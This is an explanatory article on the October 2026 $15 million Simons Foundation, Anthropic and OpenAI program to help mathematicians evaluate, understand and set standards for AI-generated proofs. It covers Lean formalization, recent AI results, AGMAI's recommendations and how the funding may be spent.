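# The $15 million commitment by the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI to help mathematicians navigate AI

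## Why did mathematicians need help with AI by October 2026?

On October 15, 2026, the Simons Foundation, a private American funder of mathematics and basic science, announced a $15 million program with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (*Simons Foundation Launches $15M Effort To Help Mathematicians Navigate AI Era*, 2026). The $15 million includes money and other resources. The partners want the program to help mathematicians evaluate AI-assisted results, learn new tools, exchange views and develop shared standards.

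Mathematicians had much less need for such a program six months earlier. Until May 2026, no AI system had solved a prominent open problem in mathematics on its own. By late September, one unreleased OpenAI model had solved more than a hundred. Computers could confirm that many of the new proofs were correct, but there were not enough people to explain them, teach them and build on them.

### How a result normally enters mathematics

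A new theorem comes with a proof, a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted facts to the new claim. The mathematicians who write the proof normally understand it, because they have spent months or years looking for it. They know which step is crucial, what they tried first and why it failed. They post a draft online and send it to a journal, whose editor asks one or more specialists, the referees, to check the argument. Referees are volunteers and often take many months. Meanwhile, the mathematicians present the proof in talks, colleagues ask difficult questions about it, and somebody finds a shorter one. After some years, the best results and proofs end up in textbooks.

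Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at UCLA, split this path into stages in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarizes the stages as proof generation, verification, exposition, publication and canonicalization, which means working a result into the standard form that later generations learn. AI is already strong at generating proofs and is quickly getting better at verifying them, but the later stages still take sustained human effort.

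When humans wrote all the proofs, hardly anyone could produce a hard one without understanding it. An AI proof may have no author who understands it. Understanding it then becomes a separate job, which the profession has never had to staff or pay for before.

### What a computer check establishes

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and formalization is the work of rewriting a proof in such a language. A person or an AI model first writes the definitions and the theorem as code, then writes the proof in far more detail than a journal would print, because Lean does not accept "clearly" or "by a standard argument" in place of a step. A small core program checks that each line follows from the axioms and earlier results. Authors can type "sorry" to leave a gap for later, and anyone can count the sorries. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra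 solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that the batch of proofs OpenAI released in August 2026 contained none.

A proof that passes the check is about as certain as mathematics gets, but humans still have to confirm that the statement in the code matches the one mathematicians set out to prove. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls this the crucial remaining bit of verification. Mismatches are easy to make. For example, Lean's main library sets one divided by zero equal to zero for convenience, so a careless formal statement about fractions can differ from its English version without anyone noticing.

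A formalization may also assume earlier theorems without proving them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system for formalizing research papers. Its formalization of one 2026 proof is 14,831 lines of Lean and assumes two older results, whose statements the researchers compared by hand with the original sources. An independent formalization of the same proof, about 33,000 lines long, assumes the same two results.

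These gaps are manageable. A harder problem is that the check confirms a theorem holds without explaining why. The core program verifies the proof one inference at a time and does not distinguish the key idea from ten pages of bookkeeping. So a proof can be certified correct even though nobody can say what makes it work, whether it would still work under a weaker assumption, or which other problems it might help solve.

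Reading the proof would settle such questions in principle, but AI proofs are hard to read. In a New Scientist interview cited in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Tao complained that a model will spend pages on something any mathematician finds obvious and then compress the hardest part into a few sentences. Human authors tend to do the reverse, and readers rely on that habit to follow a proof.

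### From one proof in May to a hundred in September

AI was useful to mathematicians before it began producing large amounts of mathematics. In 2025 AI models did unexpectedly well on problems from the mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and researchers who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to experiment with them. Some could discover and prove new results in a day that would once have taken weeks or months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Mathematicians still chose the questions and followed the answers.

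That changed on May 20, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant and C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be as large as 0.014.

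The points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. In its construction, the model replaced these with richer number systems that contain many more elements of length exactly 1. Shifting a set of points by any such element moves each point one unit, so having more of these elements yields more unit distances. The difficulty is to keep enlarging the number system without making it too sparse to be useful, and theorems that number theorists have known since the 1960s guarantee that this can be done.

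OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). It gave a shorter version of the proof that humans had digested, along with the mathematicians' own reflections. They found the original correct but more complicated than necessary. The model had controlled the behavior of many prime numbers at once, but Sawin saw that one was enough. The model had also used a slightly clumsier family of number systems than it needed, and the nine could only guess why from one line of its recorded reasoning. A Lean check would not have revealed either point, because both versions are valid.

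One of the nine, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, proposed judging any AI proof by whether it has taught us something new about the problem. His answer for this one was a qualified yes. The proof showed that deep number theory has more to offer geometry than anyone suspected, but it brought none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Others soon applied the lesson, and by August OpenAI could list five follow-up papers. One of them, with Bloom and Sawin among its four authors, disproves another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Even in this case, which is about the best one could ask for, a single proof took nine specialists, several of them among the most sought-after people in the field.

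The next announcement came on Saturday, August 1, with OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, 249 pages of manuscripts on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results included new limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions, and a proof that some infinite groups (the algebraic structures that describe symmetry) cannot be approximated by finite ones in a certain sense. Another result showed that it is hard even to estimate which point of a lattice is nearest to a given target, a problem relevant to encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

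The computing used to find all ten solutions would cost an outside customer roughly $2,000. That figure leaves out the training of the model and the staff time spent on the manuscripts, so it understates what the results cost OpenAI, but it is a fair guide to the price of the next ten. The company took responsibility for correctness and acknowledged the concerns of signatories of the Leiden Declaration, a June statement of principles for AI in mathematics. It also hoped that mathematicians would "engage deeply with these results, place them in context", which left the most demanding work to volunteers.

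That same month, a group of leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what would remain for humans to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Daniel Litt, another of the nine who had digested the unit-distance proof, saw a chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, had reported mathematical advances.

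Then, on September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered a question that people outside mathematics had heard of. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for some 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The paper's answer is yes. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force and with finite energy throughout, can form a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti while its speed grows without bound.

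About 10,000 AI agents, copies of an internal model working in parallel, found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain, who had learned to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but could not keep the driving force smooth in the process.

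Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released related results on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. He had obtained them with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and a variety of AI models. They had a Lean-verified proof by August 22, but Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof in the project "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two meant to spend time on a more elegant version. After word of their progress reached OpenAI, they hurried, and Buckmaster apologized that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". They knew the subject and had a correct proof, but the race left them too little time to make it readable.

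On September 21 OpenAI announced, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. The model had begun training on August 28, and the company said that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and that it was unsure how best to inform the field. It had approached several outside mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose first task was to advise on how to release the results. By the time OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, some mathematicians were openly protesting.

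If each of the hundred problems in the September figure got the same treatment as May's unit-distance proof, with nine experts apiece, the job would take 900 expert assignments. Most results would need fewer experts, and some experts could take several results. But often only a few dozen people worldwide can read a given proof, and they also have students to supervise and their own research to do.

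### Scarce proofs, then abundant ones

Tao described this situation before most of it happened. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the paper accompanying the Philadelphia lecture, he argues that mathematics is moving from an era of "proof scarcity" to one of "proof abundance". Nearly all of the profession's institutions date from the era of scarcity. Journals, prizes, hiring and the convention of crediting whoever proves a theorem first are all based on the assumption that correct proofs of interesting results are rare, and that anyone who has one has therefore achieved something.

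Tao expects backlogs at every stage a result goes through unless policy and culture change. AI proofs will pile up faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. Even if authors had to make every proof correct and well written, the volume would overwhelm volunteer peer review, and there would be more published papers than the community could work into definitive form. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". AI makes an existing problem much worse. Before AI could prove anything of note, the literature was already growing, major proofs were getting longer and more specialized, and referees were overworked.

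The events of the autumn support some parts of Tao's view more than others. Machines have helped most with verification, as the 17 hours for Navier–Stokes suggest, so a backlog there looks less threatening for any result that comes with a Lean proof. Write-up may also become easier, since OpenAI promised better exposition and citations in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release. But even well-written papers need readers, and the number of hours that trained mathematicians can spend reading does not rise with the number of papers.

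Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, told the Philadelphia congress that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would produce conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. If he is right, whether humans need to keep up depends on what mathematics is for. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that the gloomy picture of AI making mathematicians obsolete mistakes the main purpose of mathematics, which is not to prove theorems. Mathematicians use proofs to validate discoveries, and it would be good if AI could supply the ones that have defeated everyone. This seems right as far as it goes, and it fits the unit-distance case, where the follow-up papers came from people who had worked to understand the first one. But it does not show that Tsimerman's forecast is wrong, and a model that supplied good definitions and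 explanations would be doing much more than validating discoveries. Even then, people would know the mathematics only if they learned it, which takes teaching, seminars and time.

Tao also worries about AI companies setting the goals for mathematics, because they have financial reasons to count solved problems. When a count becomes a goal, it soon stops being a useful measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Tao wanted the profession to overhaul its culture and practices by the end of 2026, and told New Scientist, "I wish we had more time to do this slowly".

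### The Simons Foundation

Most research mathematicians already knew the Simons Foundation before it stepped in to help with AI. Jim Simons, who died in 2024, was a geometer who left academia and made a fortune with the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. He and Marilyn Simons set up the foundation in 1994, and mathematics has been at the center of its giving ever since. Much of that money goes to things that receive little government funding.

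The Simons Foundation pays for the last years of doctoral study through its dissertation fellowships, and it gives the theoretical scientists it selects as Simons Investigators stable support for long-term work. Its other grants cover travel, sabbaticals, research institutes and large collaborations among universities. It also runs its own research center in New York, the Flatiron Institute, where a group of computational mathematicians "serves as the glue" between astrophysicists, biologists, neuroscientists and quantum physicists, according to the foundation's annual report for 2025. The foundation also funds Quanta Magazine, which is editorially independent. Quanta's reporting on AI and mathematics, including the articles cited above, therefore shares a funder with the program.

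The foundation has also paid for shared infrastructure. For years, arXiv, the free server where mathematicians post their papers before journals review them, had a note at the top of every page thanking the foundation and member universities for their support. The foundation contributes to the Institute for Computer-Assisted Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies how AI and formal methods such as Lean can change mathematical reasoning. Insight Into Academia's *New AI-Focused Mathematics Institute Launches at Carnegie Mellon with NSF Backing* reports that the US National Science Foundation is the institute's main funder.

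In August 2026, the foundation published *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, a filmed interview from the Philadelphia congress. In it, Tao urged mathematicians to start asking philosophical questions about the goals and values of their field.

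## What did the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI commit?

The three partners committed a combined $15 million, partly in money and partly in access to AI models and computing time. OpenAI pledged $5 million in funding, plus access to models and computing. Anthropic valued its contribution of money, computing and use of its Claude models at $5 million in total. That leaves about $5 million for the Simons Foundation, although the announcement didn't include a figure for it. The foundation runs the program and decides who receives support, partly through an open call for proposals.

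### What the program pays for

The Simons Foundation promised "a new set of initiatives", which suggests more than one grant competition. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the support will go to workshops, conferences and other activities. OpenAI said it would give details of these later but did not name a date.

The partners want the program to help mathematicians evaluate recent AI-assisted results. Nine days before the announcement, OpenAI had released its 722 manuscripts, and it withdrew three the next day because of a sign mistake. The company warned that results without a Lean proof might still contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those manuscripts for errors before considering what they can learn from the proofs.

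The commitment is also meant to help mathematicians learn the new tools, which supports the evaluation. A topologist who has never written Lean code cannot easily tell whether a formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

The partners also hope that mathematicians will exchange views on AI and develop shared standards. Reports differ a little on the scope of these standards. EconoTimes described standards for reviewing AI-assisted results. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), described a broader discussion of how mathematicians should use the tools. That would include credit and disclosure. Torres (2026) observed in *No. 031*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, that mathematicians have no consensus yet on either.

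David Spergel, the astrophysicist who heads the foundation, said the mathematical community must lead these discussions. He described mathematics as more than proofs and theorems, calling it a collective understanding driven by human curiosity. By that standard, a workshop where thirty people learn to explain an AI proof advances mathematics, even if nobody there proves anything new.

OpenAI and Anthropic will offer AI tools and computing to researchers whom the foundation supports, who may include teams in basic sciences other than mathematics. The foundation also funds astrophysics, neuroscience, autism research, ecology and plant biology, so many more researchers than its mathematicians could be eligible. A team that simulates galaxies can use more computing than a whole mathematics department. If the other sciences draw on the same $15 million, which the reported terms do not rule out,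 they could use much of the computing.

### Money and in-kind support

In-kind support is goods or services given instead of money. In this program it means model access and computing time.

| Partner | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 million | Money, with models and computing on top |
| Anthropic | $5 million | Money, computing and Claude access combined |
| Simons Foundation | About $5 million, by subtraction | Not specified |

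OpenAI's share is the clearest. Stenlund's Swedish news report *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* (2026) described it as a donation to the foundation, so the company does not pay mathematicians directly. OpenAI said it wanted to turn AI progress into deeper human understanding and new discoveries. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to the protests.

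Reports disagreed about the size of Anthropic's commitment. EconoTimes wrote that the announcements gave no individual amount for Anthropic or the foundation. In November, 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic had committed $5 million, citing a post by the company on X.

The order of events probably explains the disagreement. Post IDs on X encode the time of posting, and they show that OpenAI posted at 10:35 a.m. New York time on October 15, about half an hour after the foundation's announcement, and Anthropic posted at 5:31 p.m. The EconoTimes article appeared overnight and seems to draw only on what the foundation and OpenAI had published. The $5 million figure is the one to use because it comes from Anthropic.

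The foundation's own share is probably $5 million, inferred by subtracting $5 million for each company from the $15 million total. This works only if the total excludes the models and computing that OpenAI offers on top of its money. If the partners counted those as, say, $2 million, the foundation would be adding $3 million. Its share could also include staff time, or money it would have spent on mathematics anyway.

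More than $5 million of the $15 million must be money, because OpenAI's whole pledge is money and Anthropic's includes some. The amount of money must also be less than the full $15 million, because Anthropic's share includes computing and model access. That is a wide range for a program that mainly pays for people's time.

Computing time helps with some of that task. Mathematicians can use it to practice with AI tools, and to run models that formalize a manuscript in Lean or test whether a proof's method also works on related problems. But to exchange views and agree on standards, they mostly need to spend time together, which takes money for plane tickets, hotel rooms and substitute lecturers.

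In-kind support is also hard to value. A company can count free use of a model at the price a customer would pay, which may be well above the company's own cost. None of the reports explains how Anthropic arrived at its $5 million or how much of it is cash.

Many researchers also have free or cheap access to AI models. By August, OpenAI had announced free use of its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. Anthropic has given researchers free credits to use Claude since May 2025. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), published 13 days after the announcement with the Simons Foundation, presents 20 partner organizations in that older scheme. It also mentions a discounted subscription for scientists and hundreds of supported projects, some in mathematics.

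For a mathematician who already has such access, another free account adds little. A large computing allowance would add more, because formalizing a long proof can require running many copies of a model for hours. Access to an internal model, like the one that wrote the October manuscripts, might add the most. The reported terms include models, tools and computing, but don't specify which models or how much computing.

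### How it compares with the AI for Math Fund

Philanthropists were already spending comparable sums on AI and mathematics. In December 2024, the trading firm XTX Markets and Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit separate from Jim Simons's hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, launched the AI for Math Fund with $9.2 million. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025) reports that the fund's first round gave about twice that, $18 million, to 29 teams, an average of about $620,000 each.

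Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* opened another round in March 2026. It offers between $100,000 and $1 million for 12 to 24 months of work, and individuals and teams anywhere in the world may apply.

The $15 million commitment is similar in size to the AI for Math Fund, although the fund's $18 million consisted of grants and the $15 million includes services. The two differ more in purpose. The fund mainly pays people to build open-source tools, datasets for training AI, and easier ways for mathematicians to use advanced systems.

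One of its first grants went to Raghu Meka of UCLA and a colleague, who are developing search methods for discovering proofs automatically. UCLA describes two tests for the project. In one, the software looks for proofs about whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In the other, the researchers apply machine learning to Sidorenko's conjecture, which predicts how often certain small patterns must appear in a large network.

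If such a project succeeds, mathematicians will have more proofs to read. The Simons program responds to a shortage of people who understand the proofs that already exist. AGMAI had argued for this kind of spending in September, when it called on AI labs to help pay for human understanding of the labs' results.

When the fund chose its first projects, automated discovery in research mathematics was still a goal. A year later, in 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved more than a hundred open problems. Open-source tools remain valuable because outsiders can inspect them and use them without a company's permission. But a shortage of machine-made proofs is no longer the main problem, so another $15 million for proof-finding software would have helped mathematicians less than the same sum spent on reading proofs.

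The two funders' areas overlap. Mathematicians need good tools to evaluate proofs, and EconoTimes noted that the foundation has paid for the development of Lean. A team building software to make Lean proofs readable could reasonably apply to either funder.

### How the foundation usually awards grants

The foundation has long paid for meetings and visits, and its existing competitions are the best guide to how it might spend the new money. Two are especially close to what the partners announced, one supporting research institutes and the other paying for small meetings.

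According to the Simons Foundation's *Targeted Grants to Institutes*, the foundation expects to make up to ten awards a year, each worth up to $750,000 over three years, including 20 percent for overhead. Established nonprofit and educational institutes in the United States and abroad may apply if they have a physical home and strengthen contacts within the international scientific community. A center that mainly serves the professors of one university does not qualify. The foundation will not provide the main funding to set up or run an institute, and it does not fund institutions in China.

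Institutes can use the money to pay visiting scholars, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, to cover visitors' travel, meals and lodging, and to hold conferences, workshops and summer schools. They can also hire administrative staff, but they cannot pay the person leading the grant an extra summer salary for running it.

Applicants write up to six pages about their plans, justify each line of a three-year budget, and state whether and how they used generative AI to develop the proposal. The foundation's scientific staff, the advisory board of its Mathematics and Physical Sciences division and a committee of outside experts review the applications. Employees of the foundation, including those at its Flatiron Institute, may not lead an application or receive money from a grant.

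The foundation gave awards to nine institutes in the round it announced in April 2026. One of them, the Oberwolfach mathematics institute in the Black Forest, uses its grant to support 40 visiting professors a year from outside Europe, who each combine a workshop there with a research visit to a European university. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California pays for scientists to take extended leave from their home institutions and join its programs. Either arrangement could work for a group that wants to spend weeks on a difficult AI proof.

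Simons Foundation International, a separate organization whose grants the Simons Foundation administers, funded that round, according to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Targeted Grants to Institutes Announced* (2026). The Simons Foundation's share of the $15 million could come from either organization.

The Simons Symposia are smaller and simpler, with each series consisting of up to three weeklong meetings on one topic or a few closely connected ones. UC Santa Cruz's *Two Open Calls* (2025), a notice to the university's researchers, explains that organizers can apply from any country without an institution's approval. The foundation handles all the expenses, so organizers receive no money to manage. It first approves a single year, then renews a successful series for up to two more meetings. Grantable's *Simons Symposia Grant Program*, an entry in a directory of grants, lists a limit of 23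 participants per meeting.

A week with 23 specialists is a good format for analyzing one hard proof, but the usual schedule is less suitable for the present backlog of proofs, which AI produced between May and October 2026. Grantable lists meetings every two years from spring 2027, so a full series would end in 2031.

The rules for institutes would also make some useful work hard to fund. Thomas Bloom's website on Erdős's problems has helped mathematicians keep track of AI results, but it could not apply on its own because it has no physical location. A professor who wants a semester without teaching to study one proof could not apply alone either, although the foundation has separate fellowships for sabbaticals. Excluding institutions in China would matter most for the shared standards, since a large part of the world's mathematics comes from there. The foundation could write different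 rules for this program, and it probably should, at least for the standards.

If all $15 million were money and the foundation spent it on full-size institute grants, it could support 20 institutes for three years. The $5 million that is certainly money could support six.

### What has happened since October

On October 19, four days after the announcement, the Simons Foundation published *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), a call for applications due by noon on December 1. The division that runs the foundation's regular institute grants also runs this call.

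The subject and date of this call suggest that it belongs to the $15 million program, but that is an inference. The regular competition for institutes had closed on September 30, so the foundation had a reason to open a separate one once the partnership was public. But the foundation was already funding work on AI and mathematics and could have planned the call before the partnership. If the call is part of the program, others may follow, because institutes are only one of the groups that might hold workshops and conferences.

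By early December, only days after the deadline, the foundation had not announced a first award or named the people who will choose the recipients. The regular institute grants from the current round will start between June and September 2027. If the Math+AI grants follow the same calendar, the first institute will receive money more than seven months after the announcement. Meetings could start sooner. In 2025 the foundation promised Symposia applicants an answer within eight weeks of the deadline, and it can pay for a workshop without first transferring money to a university.

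The foundation can disclose funding and review details at this stage, as it did for another call with the same deadline. Simons Foundation's *Utilizing the Full Power of Empire AI Request for Applications* covers research on a computing system shared by institutions in New York State. It gives a total budget of $6 million over two years and an expected six to 12 awards, and names the foundation's scientific staff and an expert committee as reviewers.

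The partners have not published a comparable budget for the $15 million program. The most important missing detail is how long the money will last. Spent in one year, $15 million would be a large addition to what mathematicians have for meetings and visits. Over five years, it would come to $3 million a year, some of it in computing time. The partners also have not said how they will divide the total between mathematics and the other sciences, or whether they will add money if the AI labs keep releasing results as quickly as they did in the autumn.

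## What had mathematicians asked AI companies to pay for?

Mathematicians had asked AI labs to pay for the work of understanding AI-generated proofs, and to let established nonprofits decide how to spend the money. The most detailed request was *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which the advisory group AGMAI published on September 29, 16 days before the Simons Foundation announced the program. AGMAI also asked the labs to stop some of their work on open problems and to change how they publish results.

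### How AGMAI formed

Twenty-five Fields medalists declared on September 11 that using famous open problems as AI benchmarks damages mathematics. OpenAI later proposed an advisory board to some mathematicians, who, with the company's agreement, instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join. AGMAI announced its launch on September 21 in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

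The nine members are François Charles (École normale supérieure, Paris), Camillo De Lellis (Institute for Advanced Study), Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge), Martin Hairer (EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London), Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford), Ravi Vakil (Stanford), Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study) and Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard). Gowers, Hairer and Witten, who is a physicist, hold Fields Medals. Srivastava also belongs to Berkeley's Simons Institute, which the Simons Foundation helped create.

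The Institute for Advanced Study, a research center in Princeton, hosts the group and helps it with IT, legal questions and communications. Members accept no pay for the work. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that only members take part in the group's conversations. Apart from ordinary confidentiality, members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult.

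AGMAI offers advice to any company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Wood explained this choice in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026): "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI." AGMAI has no power over how companies use its advice.

Hairer gave four reasons for joining. High-profile results had appeared on company websites with "abject levels of scholarship", and mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain. AI had already changed mathematical research, so he saw no point in ignoring the labs on principle. Refusing would also have made it easy for OpenAI to portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. Finally, he had signed the Fields medalists' declaration, which called on the companies to help solve these problems urgently.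 He thought it would be hypocritical to turn down a chance to talk to them just because he might be criticized for it.

He acknowledged that nine people cannot represent a profession with such varied and strongly held opinions, and that the labs can ignore their advice or use it for publicity. In a comment under Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi wrote that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet scholarly standards if they had been at all interested. He thought mathematicians would do better to organize themselves and study the new tools.

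Buzzi has a point about the simpler standards, such as citing earlier work, which don't require an advisory group. But mathematicians employed by a company would have found it difficult to publicly ask it to stop, which was the first thing AGMAI did.

### The request to stop

Before giving advice on releasing results, AGMAI objected to some labs trying advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists could not use. It wrote, "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models."

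Peter Woit of Columbia University, who writes a widely read blog on mathematics and physics, called this a "strong demand" in an update to his *A Modest Proposal* (2026). But AGMAI did not expect the labs to comply. It says that "ideally" they would not do such testing, and its other recommendations assume that they will continue.

Every commercial model is proprietary in some sense, including those that anyone can pay to use, but the context suggests that AGMAI meant internal models. If so, a lab could comply by not working on open problems or by giving mathematicians the model first. Either choice would have prevented September's race between OpenAI and the team of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

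Other mathematicians also objected to more than the quality of the releases. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." For people who take that view, a grant to study the proofs pays for work they never wanted.

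### A survey and three principles

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. The survey concerned one situation, in which OpenAI had announced that it had many results but had given no details. AGMAI then addressed recommendations to all major AI labs and said that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them.

A plurality is the largest group, which can be less than half, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. So the survey shows considerable support for the recommendations, but not that most mathematicians agreed with them.

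AGMAI summarized its position in three principles:

- Labs that produce significant mathematical results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.
- Labs that release substantial mathematics without human understanding must make sure that understanding follows, and should provide significant support for it, including funding.
- Human understanding must develop organically, led by the mathematical community. Labs should not direct it, even when the results are their own.

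Mathematicians asked labs to stop, but also to publish quickly once they have a proof, because a doctoral student may be spending years on a problem the lab has secretly solved. Under the other two principles, labs should pay for the work but have no say in how mathematicians do it.

### Two routes for releasing a result

AGMAI recommends keeping the profession's usual publishing rules wherever they still work. A mathematician who fully understands an AI-assisted proof and takes responsibility for it should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks about it, as with any other theorem.

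Whether a proof can follow the traditional route depends on whether people understand it, not on how much of it AI wrote. A number theorist who has mastered the argument can take that route even if a model wrote every line. A lab whose staff cannot follow the proof has to do more, and AGMAI set out five technical norms for such releases.

**Citation and exposition.** AGMAI wants the labs to clean up a manuscript before releasing it, so that mathematicians do not have to. It wants them to search the literature for every idea related to the proof and cite the papers that introduced it, even if the model found the idea independently. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that AI output often includes plagiarism. A model that has learned from thousands of papers can easily present someone else's method as new.

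AGMAI also said the lab should have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. It complained of wordy reasoning and invented terminology that make proofs almost incomprehensible. It accepts that current models may not write or credit sources as well as a good mathematician, but still expects labs to get the best results they can from them.

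AGMAI said that results should go promptly into a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls. Each paper needs a permanent, citable identifier and a record of later changes, and AGMAI would also like readers to be able to comment. A proof on a company's website can change or disappear, which causes problems for anyone building on it. AGMAI also strongly recommended that labs stop using mathematical releases to market their models.

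AGMAI said that for every result, a lab should publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken, the estimated computing cost and at least a summary of the model's written reasoning. It also encouraged labs to share the model's original output from before the clean-up.

Woit had called for something similar on September 9, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He suggested that mathematicians adopt a rule from experimental science, where researchers describe how they ran an experiment as well as what they found. This would let others learn the method, help settle who deserves credit, and show whether a result took one prompt or needed original human work.

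A reader named Andrew objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspiration, and that a proof a computer can verify is already easier to reproduce than most research. Woit replied that mathematicians needed to know how the tools were producing results to decide what to do about them, and that reproducibility was not his concern. His argument for disclosure is better than one based on reproducibility, because outsiders could not rerun the prompts on an internal model.

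The computing for OpenAI's ten August results would have cost a customer about $2,000, while Woit cites an estimate of more than $10 million for Navier–Stokes. A university department could afford the first but not the second. Woit also wanted to know what data OpenAI had trained its model on, because it might include other people's unpublished ideas. Training data is not on AGMAI's list, so a dispute over credit could remain even if a lab followed this norm completely.

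**Formalization.** Labs should formalize their proofs as far as possible and meet the standards of people who already do this work. That includes providing a "challenge file" for comparator, a program that checks Lean proofs. The challenge file states the theorem without its proof, and comparator confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that statement without extra assumptions. One of Woit's readers worried that a million lines of Lean might contain an assumption that amounts to the result itself. Comparator would catch that, and people would only have to read the short challenge file to check that it states the right theorem.

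AGMAI also asked for files that describe the formalization and link it to the written paper. If formalizing a proof would take too long, the lab can release the paper first, as long as it states clearly how much of the proof a computer has checked.

A lab should explain how it came to use AI on each problem. If it releases many results together, it should also publish an overview of how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether a model solves most problems of a certain kind or one in a hundred. The October 6 release contained 372 families of related results, from attempts at about 4,000 problems.

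Following the five norms would be little work for a lab compared with finding the proofs. Models can do much of the searching, rewriting and formalizing, and the lab already has the prompts and the list of failures. The main drawbacks for the lab are delay and some loss of secrecy. Publishing a failure rate would also make its announcements less impressive.

### Who should pay, and who should choose

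As the second step, AGMAI recommends that labs help mathematicians understand the results, absorb them into the field and look for applications. The amount of support should depend on how important and complex the results are, because that determines how much work they create.

AGMAI suggested long-term research groups and summer schools on complicated proofs, according to 凤凰网. A small group may need months to work through a proof, find out which steps matter and write a version that others can learn from. Once a few people understand the proof, a summer school can teach it to fifty students.

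AGMAI wanted separate nonprofits, rather than the labs or AGMAI itself, to choose which of these efforts to fund. These nonprofits already exist and have established procedures for awarding money.

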